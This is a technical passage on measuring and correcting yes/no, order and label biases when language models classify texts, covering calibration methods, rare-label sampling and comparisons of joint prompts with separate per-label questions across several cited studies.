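In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported a bias towards "yes" in three language models that judged whether sentences were grammatical. Later models lean in both directions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models questions such as whether "must" implies "probably", with reasoning turned off where possible. The table shows some of their results for questions without a negation, which are the closest to a question about a label:

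| Model | Accuracy when "yes" was right | Accuracy when "no" was right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | +96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | +34.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | +2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | −21.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | −54.3 |

The two smallest models in the table lean very strongly in opposite directions. The moderate differences are harder to interpret, because the questions with the answer "no" tested different rules of inference from those with the answer "yes" and may have been harder or easier. The study's own bias measure also includes negated questions, and on that measure Opus 4.7 leans towards "no" by 25 points.

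Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a task closer to labelling. He had five models classify legal texts, first by choosing between two options ("Valid" or "Void") and then by answering a yes/no question about the first option. On the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o rejected the first option 37% of the time when choosing between the two options and 63% of the time in the yes/no format. The other four models also rejected it more often in the yes/no format.

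Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. He also asked whether the models *disagreed* that the first option was right, so that "no" meant choosing it. GPT-4o had chosen the first option 2,129 times in the original format, so consistent answers would have included 2,129 "no"s. It gave only 1,476, and all five models gave fewer "no"s than consistency required. Braun instead compared each model's "no"s with the number of times it had originally chosen the *second* option.

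The models chose the first option less often under both new wordings, possibly because of order bias in the original format, which always named that option first. The experiment can't distinguish this from an actual tendency to reject labels. Some of the change was an improvement, since the yes/no format increased the number of correct rejections for all five models. Still, switching formats halfway through a project could greatly change how common a label appears, even if the texts are the same.

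A model's lean towards "yes" or "no" can also depend on how the user obtains the score. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the same model wrote its probabilities as text, it favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. A test for bias should therefore use the same model, question and type of score as the real project.

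Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the model's answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the balance of "accept" and "reject" examples could make a model accept too much, but did not find that it could make a model reject too much. The evidence for this asymmetry is limited, because it comes from only one set of mostly "reject" examples per dataset. Balancing the examples, or averaging over several sets, reduced the problem.

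Where human labels are available, two error rates for each label show whether a model assigns it too rarely or too often. One is the share of texts with the label that the model missed, and the other is the share of texts without the label that the model wrongly gave it to. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Zephyr missed 73% of offensive texts and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. If offensive texts are rare, overall accuracy can be high even when a model misses most of them.

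### Subtracting a baseline

When no human labels are available, researchers can estimate the model's bias toward each label by asking it the same questions about a text with no content, such as "N/A". Hasan and colleagues trace this idea to Zhao and others (2021), who used it to correct answer probabilities in prompts with worked examples.

Suppose a paper gets scores of 0.80 for "new finding", 0.60 for "technical advance" and 0.30 for "interesting hypothesis", while the empty text gets 0.75, 0.30 and 0.20. Subtracting the log-odds of 0.75 (1.10) from the log-odds of 0.80 (1.39) gives a corrected score of 0.29 for "new finding".

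| Label | *p* for the paper | *p* for the empty text | Difference in log-odds | Log-odds of the label's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.33 | 1.62 |
| Technical advance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.25 | −1.87 | −0.62 |
| Interesting hypothesis | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 | −2.50 | −1.96 |

The correction changes the choice from "new finding" to "technical advance". The model's probability of answering yes to "new finding" is almost as high for an empty text as for the abstract, so the abstract adds little support for that label. It adds much more support for "technical advance", raising its odds from 0.43 to 1.5.

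Subtracting the baseline is a mistake if the baseline reflects a real difference in how common the labels are. In Li's sample, 79% of the papers are new findings, so a baseline of 0.75 could be a sensible expectation about biomedical papers. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after reading a text are the log-odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence in the text. Subtracting the baseline leaves only the evidence, which treats all the labels as equally common. Adding back the log-odds of each label's actual share (79.0%, 13.4% and 7.6%) makes "new finding" the top label again.

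An empty text also works poorly for yes/no questions, because the right answer is "No" for every label. A model might give one label 0.001 and another 0.0001, and this meaningless difference would shift the comparison by 2.3. Hasan and colleagues mention a later method that instead uses the average prediction over a batch of real texts. This avoids the problem, but a label that is common in the batch can still look like one the model favours.

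### Fitting a correction to human labels

Human labels can show how much of the baseline is bias. The team has people judge every label for each text in a random sample, then uses the results to fit a threshold or a correction. It needs a second sample to test the result, because a threshold looks better on the texts used to fit it.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* uses 200 labelled texts to choose between three kinds of threshold: the same one for every label, a separate one fitted to each label, or a shared one that makes the average number of labels per text match the human average. It also uses these texts to help choose the prompt and several other settings. With so many choices based on so few texts, each one risks fitting noise.

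A logistic correction, often called Platt scaling, adjusts the score itself:

log-odds(corrected *p*) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(*p*)

For each label, a logistic regression finds the *a* and *b* that best predict the human labels. A negative *a* corrects a lean towards "yes", and a *b* below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. For example, if *a* is −0.8 and *b* is 0.5, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.66. The baseline correction is the special case where *b* is 1 and *a* is minus the log-odds for the empty text.

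As long as *b* is positive, the correction keeps the texts in the same order for any one label, so changing the threshold could have the same effect on a yes/no decision about that label. But the correction also makes scores comparable between labels, which matters when the task is to choose the label with the highest score.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) applied a similar approach to models that judge other models' outputs. These judges were good at accepting correct outputs but poor at rejecting wrong ones, and a regression fitted to human judgements corrected for this bias towards acceptance.

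No threshold helps if right and wrong answers have the same scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models decided whether documents were relevant to a search and called far too many relevant. Their average confidence was above 95% even when they were wrong, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would probably have removed few errors. Changing the threshold also has little effect when a model mostly writes a few round numbers as its probabilities. In the *Beyond Calibration* tests, 70% of the probabilities Qwen wrote were either 0.05 or 0.95, so most thresholds between them would give nearly the same labels.

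Written probabilities also need to be converted to logarithms before rescaling. The usual rescaling method, temperature scaling, works like the temperature setting in decoding, with a value fitted to labelled texts. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that without the conversion, the method's exponential formula flattens the probabilities. For example, 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.73 and 0.27 even at a temperature of 1.

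They tested this on Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral, which wrote probabilities for all the labels in one answer. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. For Mixtral on a task with six emotions, the error fell from 16.9% to 4.9%. Accuracy stayed at 51.4%, because dividing every score by the same number can't change the winner. For the same reason, a single temperature can't correct a lean towards one particular label. (With separate questions, the equivalent is to divide the log-odds by the temperature. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they need replacing with values such as 0.001 and 0.999.)

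### Why rare labels need more texts

A random sample of 200 papers contains only about 15 interesting hypotheses, so any estimate for that label is rough. If the model scores 12 of the 15 above the threshold, the estimated share it finds is 80%, but the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. At the same rate, the interval for the roughly 158 new findings is 73% to 85%. One or two unusual papers can also greatly shift a threshold fitted to only 15.

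Getting 50 interesting hypotheses by random sampling would take about 660 papers. Having people label extra papers that the model scored fairly high for that label takes less work. Choosing papers by score doesn't bias the logistic correction, because the correction estimates how often the label is right at a given score. Choosing papers that experts have already given the label does bias it, by making the label look more common than it is. Either way, estimates of the share of hypotheses found need weights, because the sample no longer has the same mix of papers as the whole collection.

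*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which training a classifier on extra examples of rare labels improved the labels it assigned but worsened its calibration.

Teams should also check calibration separately for each label, because the average across labels can look good even when the scores for a rare label are badly calibrated. If a project has 24 labels and about two apply to each text, about 22 scores should be close to zero, and many of those are easy to get right.

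### Comparing the finalists

Calibration doesn't resolve overlapping labels, because several "yes" answers can all be correct. Wang and colleagues give an example from the SIGHT study of a comment that praises a lecturer's intuitive style, describes the writer's own college and ends with "Thanks MIT!". It belongs under teaching methods, personal experience and gratitude. If the project allows only one label, choosing the highest score may mean relying on a meaningless difference. One solution is a fixed rule, such as "technical advance takes priority over new finding", if the researchers can justify it.

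Another is to compare only the labels that remain plausible:

1. Ask about each label separately and correct the scores.
2. Keep the labels that score close to the highest one. If only one remains, assign it.
3. If two remain, ask the model which fits better, then ask again with the two labels in the opposite order.
4. Average the two results, and send texts with conflicting answers to a person if the choice matters.

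The comparison is a short joint prompt, so it brings order effects back, but running it in both orders measures them for each text. Suppose the model gives "technical advance" a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second (these numbers are also invented). The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20. Their average, 0.32, is the model's preference for "technical advance" and corresponds to a probability of 0.58. Half their difference, 0.52, is the effect of order. If being first adds the same amount to the log-odds of either label, averaging cancels the order effect exactly. It also cancels the effect of option letters if the letters stay with their positions.

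This takes two extra prompts for each text with two finalists and six for each text with three, since three finalists make three pairs. The shortlist should therefore stay small.

Some indirect evidence supports comparing only closely competing labels. The staged prompts in the SIGHT study improved overall agreement only a little, but the stage that offered just general feedback, teaching methods and "none" separated the first two categories better than the full list did.

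Comparing every pair of labels seems to be worse than asking about each label separately. Ma and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 70B, adding "none" as an extra label and combining the results into a score for each label. F1 was between 0.02 and 0.18 lower on four tasks. For seven groups of emotions, comparing pairs also took 28 prompts per text instead of seven. They ran each pair only once, so order bias may have contributed to the lower scores, and they did not test a shortlist.

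The main risk of a shortlist is that it leaves out the correct label, which the comparison then can't choose. A team can measure how often this happens on its human-labelled sample, and widen the shortlist if it happens too often.

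## Whether separate questions give better labels

Asking about each label separately and correcting the scores takes more work than writing one joint prompt. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on whether a team wants labels that stay the same when someone reorders the list, probabilities that reflect how likely each label is, or more accurate labels.

Separate questions guarantee stability, because there is no list to reorder. They do not guarantee better probabilities or more correct labels, and a change of format can improve one while harming the other. For example, one model might label 60% of papers correctly and always be 99% confident, while another labels 50% correctly and is always 50% confident. The first model has more correct labels but worse probabilities.

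The accuracy of a joint prompt already reflects any loss from order bias, at least for the order tested. If a joint prompt is still more accurate than separate questions, the model probably gains more from seeing all the labels together than it loses to order bias.

### What Li measured

Li proposed separate questions as a remedy for order effects, but did not test whether they give better labels. The April 2025 version of the study reports flip rates for joint prompts and probabilities for separate questions, but does not compare the two formats on accuracy or stability. The abstract of a later version calls asking separate questions a practical solution, but the evidence it cites is about joint prompts, whose labels change with order and alter the results of a regression.

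Li could have made the comparison without new data, having already collected answers in both formats from three models on all 816 papers, along with the expert labels. Li only needed to choose the label with the highest separate probability for each paper and count how many matched the expert label.

Li did report how decisive the separate probabilities were, using a reliability score:

*R* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1/*k*))

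Here *p*ᵢ is the normalised probability of label *i*, and *k* is the number of labels. The score is 0 when all the labels are equally probable. With three labels, it reaches its maximum of 1.10 when one label has all the probability. Li counted labels with scores up to 0.36 as unreliable. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 give roughly that score. 45.8% of the 8B model's labels were unreliable, compared with 9.7% for the 70B model and 5.0% for the 405B model.

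The 8B model also had the highest flip rates, so the score and the flips agree to some extent. They agree less well across categories. For the 8B model, 36% of "technical advance" papers had unreliable scores, compared with 46% of "new finding" papers, yet "technical advance" labels flipped more often. A decisive probability can also be wrong, so accuracy still has to be checked separately.

### Four tasks with Llama 3

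Ma and colleagues compared the formats using Llama 3 70B Instruct on four tasks where people often disagree about the right label. HateXplain (hateful posts) and MSP-Podcast (emotions in podcast speech) allow one label per text. GoEmotions (seven groups of emotions) and MFRC (six moral concerns in Reddit posts) allow several.

For each text, the researchers asked about one label at a time and recorded the probability that the model called it "reasonable". They compared this with three ways of using a joint prompt:

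- **First-step probabilities.** When the model is about to write its first label, this method compares each label's score with the score for "none". The probability of a label is 1 / (1 + exp(*z*(none) − *z*(label))).
- **Written labels.** Every label in the model's answer gets a probability of almost 1, and every other label gets almost 0.
- **Highest over steps.** This method records every label's probability each time the model writes a label, then keeps the highest value. If "technical advance" has a probability of 0.04 at the first step and 0.85 at the second, it gets 0.85.

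The target for each label was the share of human annotators who chose it, *h*. Two measures compare the model's probabilities *p* with these shares. For the multi-label tasks, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

−Σ [*h* ln *p* + (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where the sum runs over the labels. The L1 distance is simply Σ |*p* − *h*|. Lower is better for both, but NLL punishes confident mistakes much more. If every annotator chose a label, giving it a probability of 0.40 adds 0.92 to the NLL, while giving it 0.001 adds 6.91. The same two errors add 0.60 and 0.999 to the L1 distance.

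The third measure, example-F1, compares the model's labels with the annotators' labels. For each text, it is twice the number of labels they share, divided by the number the model gave plus the number the annotators gave. A paper that should have only "new finding" but also gets "technical advance" scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. When the model and the annotators each give every text exactly one label, each score is 1 or 0, so the average is the same as accuracy.

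| Task | Measure | First-step probabilities | Written labels | Separate questions | Highest over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | NLL | 1.66 | 9.86 | 0.91 | – |
| | L1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 | – |
| | F1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | – |
| MSP-Podcast | NLL | 2.63 | 13.65 | 1.55 | – |
| | L1 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 1.45 | – |
| | F1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| GoEmotions | NLL | 23.93 | 24.11 | 3.60 | 4.04 |
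| | L1 | 4.71 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| | F1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| MFRC | NLL | 5.34 | 19.70 | 2.49 | 2.32 |
| | L1 | 1.85 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| | F1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Separate questions have a better NLL than the first-step probabilities on all four tasks, and the gap on GoEmotions is very large. Much of that gap comes from how bad the first-step probabilities are. On GoEmotions, MFRC and HateXplain, they score worse than guessing without reading the text. Giving every label a probability of 0.5 would score 4.85 on GoEmotions and 4.16 on MFRC, and a uniform guess among HateXplain's three labels would score 1.10.

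The L1 distance on GoEmotions suggests why. It was 4.71 out of a maximum of 7, which means the method gave high probabilities to many labels that few or no annotators chose. If the model gives "none" a very low probability, almost any emotion will score higher. The F1 of 0.27 is consistent with this, since giving all seven labels to a text with one correct label would score 0.25.

The NLL figures for the written labels are even less informative, because they depend on the number substituted for zero. The study's printed formula covers only the labels people chose, but the study's results fit the fuller formula above. On both multi-label tasks, the NLL of the written labels is almost exactly 18.4 times their L1 distance, which is what the fuller formula gives if zero is replaced with 0.00000001. Using 0.01 instead would have cut both NLL figures by three quarters without changing any labels.

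On L1 distance, separate questions did worse than the first-step probabilities on both single-label tasks and worse than the written labels on MFRC, and they roughly tied with the written labels on GoEmotions. The two measures together suggest that separate questions mainly make the model less confident when it is wrong, which helps a team that wants to set thresholds or send uncertain texts to a person. They do not bring the average probability closer to the share of annotators who chose each label.

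The effect on the labels themselves varied by dataset. Compared with the written labels, separate questions raised F1 by 0.04 on GoEmotions, lowered it by 0.08 on MFRC and 0.11 on HateXplain, and made no difference on MSP-Podcast. NLL and F1 diverged most clearly on HateXplain, where separate questions had the best NLL and the worst F1 of the methods in the table.

The wording may explain some of the losses. A label can be reasonable without being the best one, so a model asked whether each label is "reasonable" could answer yes for both "hateful" and "offensive" on the same post. When an experiment changes both the question and the format, we can't tell how much each contributed.

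### Getting similar results from one answer

The highest-over-steps method did about as well as separate questions. On MFRC it was better on all three measures. On GoEmotions it had a slightly lower L1 distance but somewhat worse NLL and F1. It takes one request per text instead of six or seven, and the only extra work is saving the probabilities at each step.

Taking each label's highest probability across the steps works because a label that looks very unlikely at one step may be nearly certain at the next. The resulting probabilities can also add up to more than 1, as a multi-label task requires.

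But this is still a joint prompt, so both listing order and generation order can affect the result. A label that the model never considers also keeps a low probability. The method doesn't help with single-label tasks, where the model writes only one label. It may be the better choice for a team that wants usable multi-label probabilities and has already found that order makes little difference on its texts.

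Neither format came close to a trained classifier on the final labels. Ma and colleagues also trained BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, on labelled examples from each task. Its F1 was 0.66 on HateXplain, 0.38 on MSP-Podcast, 0.64 on GoEmotions and 0.82 on MFRC, higher than any of the prompting methods. But its probabilities were worse on HateXplain, where its NLL was 2.69, compared with 0.91 for separate questions. A team with thousands of labelled texts should probably consider training a classifier before working on the format of its prompts.

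### Twenty-four labels in one form

Langner and colleagues compared separate yes/no questions with a single prompt that asked for a JSON answer marking each of the 24 labels "true" or "false". Macro F1 in the table is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common labels count more.

| Model and training | One form, macro | Separate, macro | One form, micro | Separate, micro |
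|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B, trained on all 24 labels | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.897 | 0.898 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on all 24 labels | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no further training | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.300 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 1B, tested on a label left out of training | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.340 | 0.178 |

Separate questions were clearly better without training, but the format made little difference after training on all the labels. Langner and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the errors Gemma made when writing structured answers. Avoiding those errors helps anyone who uses a very small model, but it is little evidence that separate questions improve judgement. A larger model that fills in 24 fields without trouble might gain nothing from them.

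For the last row, the researchers trained Gemma on 23 labels and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each label. Training cut the micro F1 of separate questions from 0.445 to 0.178, while the form improved slightly. Micro F1 is normally higher than macro F1 in these results, but here it is much lower, so the model must have done especially badly on labels that were common or that it assigned often. A team using a model trained to answer yes/no questions about a fixed set of labels should test each new label before relying on it.

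All of these scores measure agreement with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. It labelled each text three times with a joint prompt that asked for a JSON form, and the majority answer became the reference. Any order effect in that prompt is therefore part of the reference, and a small model given the same kind of prompt might reproduce it. This could have raised the form's scores, which makes the advantage of separate questions without training a little more convincing.

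Two people checked 200 of the texts. Their agreement with DeepSeek, on a measure equivalent to F1, was 0.82 and 0.80, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.79). These figures may be too high, because the annotators mostly corrected DeepSeek's labels instead of labelling the texts themselves. When they labelled a small set without seeing DeepSeek's labels, agreement fell slightly.

### Four choices or four yes/no questions

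The largest loss from separate questions was in *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025), which tested how well models that accept images can identify a bird's order, family, genus and species. The standard prompt offered four options at one of these levels. The three wrong options were those that an image-matching program rated most similar to the picture.

For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers also turned each option into its own statement, such as "The bird in the image belongs to the order of Passeriformes", and asked whether it was correct. The table shows the results on 5,794 photographs. The middle row is calculated from the published average over all four levels.

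| Measure | Four choices | Four yes/no questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 65.5% | 51.7% | −13.8 |
| Average for order, family and genus | 86.0% | 67.1% | −18.9 |
| All four levels correct | 43.8% | 16.2% | −27.5 |

The last row exaggerates the fall in accuracy because it counts an answer only if it is right at all four levels. Average accuracy over the four levels fell from about 81% to 63%. If errors at different levels were independent, 43% of photographs would be labeled correctly at every level in the first case and 16% in the second, which is close to the actual results.

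The scoring was also harsh on the yes/no format. A photograph counted as correct only if the model answered "Yes" exactly once, to the right statement. Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" were 0.95 for the right order, 0.60 for a wrong one and 0.05 for the other two. The highest probability identifies the right order, but the study would have counted this as an error because the model said "Yes" twice. (The description also mentions a majority vote that includes the standard prompt's answer, without explaining how this fits with the rule.)

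Guessing also succeeds less often under this rule. A model that knows nothing about a bird picks the right option out of four 25% of the time. If it answers four yes/no questions at random, it says "Yes" only to the right one 6% of the time. As a rough estimate, suppose the model knew the species in 54% of photographs and guessed in the others. It would then score 65.5% with four choices and 57% with yes/no questions. On that assumption, fewer lucky guesses explain more than half of the drop for species. For the higher levels, the same calculation explains only about 3.5 of the 18.9 points.

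The rest could be due to photographs with two or more "Yes" answers, whose number the study does not report, or to the model losing the chance to compare the options, which is the explanation Tan and colleagues prefer. Choosing the label with the highest probability of "Yes" for each photograph would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### What the other labels contribute

A list of labels helps the model by restricting the answer to one of those labels and by showing the alternatives each label must be distinguished from.

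With separate questions, a program can still limit the result to one label by picking the highest score. It is harder to restore the comparison between labels. For example, a paper might introduce a sequencing method and report three gene variants found with it. Asked about each label separately, a model could reasonably say yes to both "technical advance" and "new finding", and a tiny difference between the scores would decide the label. In a joint prompt, the model has to weigh the method against the variants, which is the comparison the researcher wants.

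Showing labels together can also clarify what each one means. "New finding" could cover almost any research paper, but next to "technical advance" and "interesting hypothesis" it more clearly means a result about the world rather than a method or an idea. With separate questions, the definition has to make this distinction, for example by saying "a new result about biology or medicine, not merely a new way of obtaining results". This wording distinguishes the label from "technical advance", the most similar alternative, without adding a list whose order could affect the answer, though it still needs testing.

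The available results only partly support the contrast argument. It fits the losses on HateXplain and the birds, where the labels were close and only one could be right. In Langner and colleagues' results, PLLuM-8B had a higher F1 with the joint form on four labels that are close in meaning: "offensive" (0.855 against 0.808), "vulgar" (0.822 against 0.707), "disgusting" (0.666 against 0.529) and "hurtful" (0.821 against 0.798). We would expect this if seeing the neighbouring labels helped. But with Gemma 3 1B, separate questions were slightly better on all four, and on 21 of the 24 labels overall.

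A longer list doesn't always help either. When Tan and colleagues put the full classification of all 200 bird species before the four-choice question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on species fell from 65.5% to 52.7%. They suggest that the extra text drew attention away from the image. When the task gave the bird's name in words instead of a picture, the same addition raised the share of birds placed correctly at every level from 66.3% to 74.8%. Contrast between labels is probably most useful when the list is short and each label could plausibly fit the text.

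A model can compare "technical advance" with "new finding" only if both are in the prompt, but in an ordinary prompt one of them has to come first, which allows order bias. It may still be possible to keep the comparison without the bias. Set-LLM stops the options from drawing on each other but lets the final token draw on them all, and it lost no accuracy in the tests described earlier. This suggests that the useful comparison happens mostly when the model chooses its answer, and that letting later labels draw on earlier ones adds little.

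### Which format suits which task

For a single-label task with a few similar labels, a joint prompt is the better starting point, provided the team measures order effects and corrects them if necessary. The most relevant evidence from text comes from HateXplain, where the joint prompt had an F1 of 0.58 and separate questions had 0.47.

Separate questions make more sense for multi-label tasks, where the model doesn't need to choose between labels. Even there, they may not do better, as the loss on MFRC shows. They are more worthwhile if the team needs an adjustable threshold for each label, expects to add labels later, or uses a model too small to fill in a long form reliably. If the model easily confuses two labels, the shortlist comparison described earlier can let it compare them directly again.

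These recommendations are tentative because the text results come from Llama 3 and two smaller models, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may have less need to compare labels side by side, but they may also show less order bias on the same texts, so it is hard to predict which format would gain more. Reiter and colleagues' results on tweets show that the format can still change how common a label appears to be, but they don't show which format is more accurate.

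A team can compare the two formats on its own texts with a few hundred human labels. Both prompts should use the same definitions, and the team should run the joint prompt with the labels in at least two orders, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky order. For a single-label task, the separate questions should count as correct when the right label has the highest corrected score, whether or not it is the only label to get a "Yes".

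Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes more texts than people often expect. Suppose the joint prompt labels 150 of 200 papers correctly and separate questions label 140 correctly (invented numbers). If 20 papers are right only with the joint prompt and 10 only with separate questions, McNemar's test gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.10, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. If only one format is right on 30 of every 200 papers, a team would need roughly 470 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. If the formats still look equally accurate with that many papers, stability and cost are better grounds for choosing between them.

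## Correcting order effects while keeping all labels in one prompt

A joint prompt lets the model compare similar labels, so a team may prefer to keep it and correct for order. Telling the model that order doesn't matter may not help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options in exam questions were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, its preference for certain letters, measured as a standard deviation, rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered it only to 4.5, and using numbers instead of letters lowered it to 3.8.

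More effective remedies either run the prompt under several orders, or estimate the model's preference and remove it from the probabilities.

### Averaging over several orders

Permutation averaging runs the joint prompt under *m* listing orders, translates the letters back into labels and averages the probabilities:

*P*avg(label | *x*) = (1/*m*) Σₒ *P*(the label's letter in order *o* | *x*, *o*)

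When a provider returns only text, the final label is the one the model chooses most often across the orders. Using every possible order makes the result independent of the original order, because every starting order produces the same set of prompts. This takes *K*! calls per text for *K* labels, or 6 calls for three labels, 24 for four and 120 for five.

Rotating the list takes only *K* calls and still puts each label in each position once. Here are invented results for one biomedical paper, with the letter each label had in brackets:

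| Order of the list | Interesting hypothesis | Technical advance | New finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, advance, finding | **53%** (A) | 13% (B) | 33% (C) |
| Advance, finding, hypothesis | 33% (C) | 22% (A) | **45%** (B) |
| Finding, hypothesis, advance | 33% (B) | 10% (C) | **56%** (A) |
| Average | 40% | 15% | **45%** |

The original order alone gives "interesting hypothesis", but across the three orders "new finding" wins the vote two to one and also has the highest average. If each label gets one vote, as would happen with a model that always answered "A", that is a good reason to send the text to a person.

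Rotations don't balance which labels are neighbours. "Technical advance" comes right after "interesting hypothesis" in two of the three lists and never right before it. Someone who started from the reversed list would run the other three orders and might get a different answer. Adding the rotations of the reversed list puts each pair of labels in both orders equally often, but takes 2*K* calls. With four labels, four calls can achieve the same balance. The orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 put each label in each position once and right after every other label once. Balancing neighbours may not matter much in practice, since Zheng and colleagues got similar results from other sets of orders that paired each option once with each letter.

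Rotations take as many calls as separate questions but process more text, because every call repeats the whole list. The earlier example had 24 labels of 20 tokens each, after 500 tokens of instructions and text. With prefix caching, separate questions process 980 tokens per text, while rotations process 500 + 24 × 480 = 12,020. For three labels the totals are 560 and 680, so the difference hardly matters.

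A team can save calls by running the original and reversed lists first, then running the remaining orders only for texts where the two disagree. In the earlier example of 200 abstracts, where 32 labels changed, this would take 2 × 200 + 4 × 32 = 528 calls instead of 1,200. This shortcut loses the guarantee, though, because a text that gets the same label under two orders may get a different one under a third.

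Averaging often improves accuracy as well as stability. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took a majority vote over every order of the options in a set of school science questions, and all four models tested became more accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that rotating the options corrected more answers than it made wrong, but that averaging also made the probabilities less extreme and sometimes changed answers the model had been confident about. A team that uses a confidence threshold should therefore refit it after averaging.

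Some labels only make sense in certain positions. As He and colleagues point out, "none of the above" refers to the options before it, so it makes no sense at the top of a list. "None of these labels" would work in any position.

### Estimating the preference for each letter

Zheng and colleagues developed a cheaper method called PriDe, which runs the rotations on a small sample of texts to learn how strongly the model prefers each letter. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two things:

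*P*(letter *i* | *x*, *o*) ∝ prior(*i*) × belief(label with letter *i* | *x*)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter, and the belief is how well it thinks the label fits the text. Over a full set of rotations, each letter stands for each label once, so the beliefs contribute equally to every letter. Averaging the log-probabilities of each letter over the *K* rotations therefore leaves only the prior, apart from a constant:

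prior(*i*) = exp(*L*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*L*ⱼ), where *L*ᵢ = (1/*K*) Σₒ ln *P*(letter *i* | *x*, *o*)

In the table above, A has probabilities of 0.53, 0.22 and 0.56. Using the unrounded probabilities, exp(*L*) is 0.406 for A, 0.271 for B and 0.226 for C. Dividing these by their sum gives priors of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so this model favours A whatever A stands for. Since A is always first, its prior combines the effects of letter and position, and PriDe doesn't need to separate them.

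PriDe averages the priors from the sampled texts, then runs each remaining text once, in the original order, and divides each letter's probability by its prior. Suppose a second paper gets 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.35 for C. Dividing by the priors gives 1.00, 0.67 and 1.40, so the label changes from A ("interesting hypothesis") to C ("new finding").

With a 5% sample of Li's 816 papers, this method would take 41 × 3 + 775 = 898 calls, compared with 2,448 for rotating the labels for every paper. The method needs log-probabilities, which GPT-3.5 didn't provide, so the researchers sampled 100 answers per prompt. For most projects, that much sampling would cancel the reduction in calls.

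Across 20 models and three sets of questions, PriDe reduced the bias more than rotations did for the same small number of extra calls. The estimated priors were stable for samples of 2% to 20% of the questions. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the option the model had ranked second. Priors estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

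### Using a text with no content

Contextual calibration applies the baseline correction described earlier to a joint prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, divided each label's probability by its probability when "N/A" replaced the text:

corrected(label | *x*) ∝ *P*(label | *x*) / *P*(label | "N/A")

"Calibrate Before Use" reports that GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive in one prompt that contained a negative and a positive film review as examples. The correction divides each label's score by its score for "N/A". A review that scored 58% positive would get 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so its label would change to negative. The paper averages the results for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, which takes three extra calls for a whole project.

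The correction raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points. But those models had much stronger biases than current ones, mostly from the worked examples and from how common the label names were. On a balanced set of 14 topics, for example, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

PriDe's rotations pair every label with every letter, so it removes the model's preference for certain letters but not its preference for certain labels. Contextual calibration removes both, even where the preference for certain labels reflects how common they really are.

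It also assumes that the model treats "N/A" as an absence of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where this assumption fails. The model had to decide whether a sentence answered a question, and when both were "N/A" it leaned towards yes, apparently because they matched. A label such as "other" could cause a similar problem, since it is arguably the right label for an abstract that contains only "N/A".

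### When the preference varies from text to text

PriDe and contextual calibration apply the same correction to every text, so they can remove only a preference that all the texts share. Suppose the priors for A, B and C are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 on half of the texts and 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 on the other half. The average priors are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Dividing by them leaves the ratio between A and C unchanged, even though one of the two has an advantage of 1.8 to 1 on every text.

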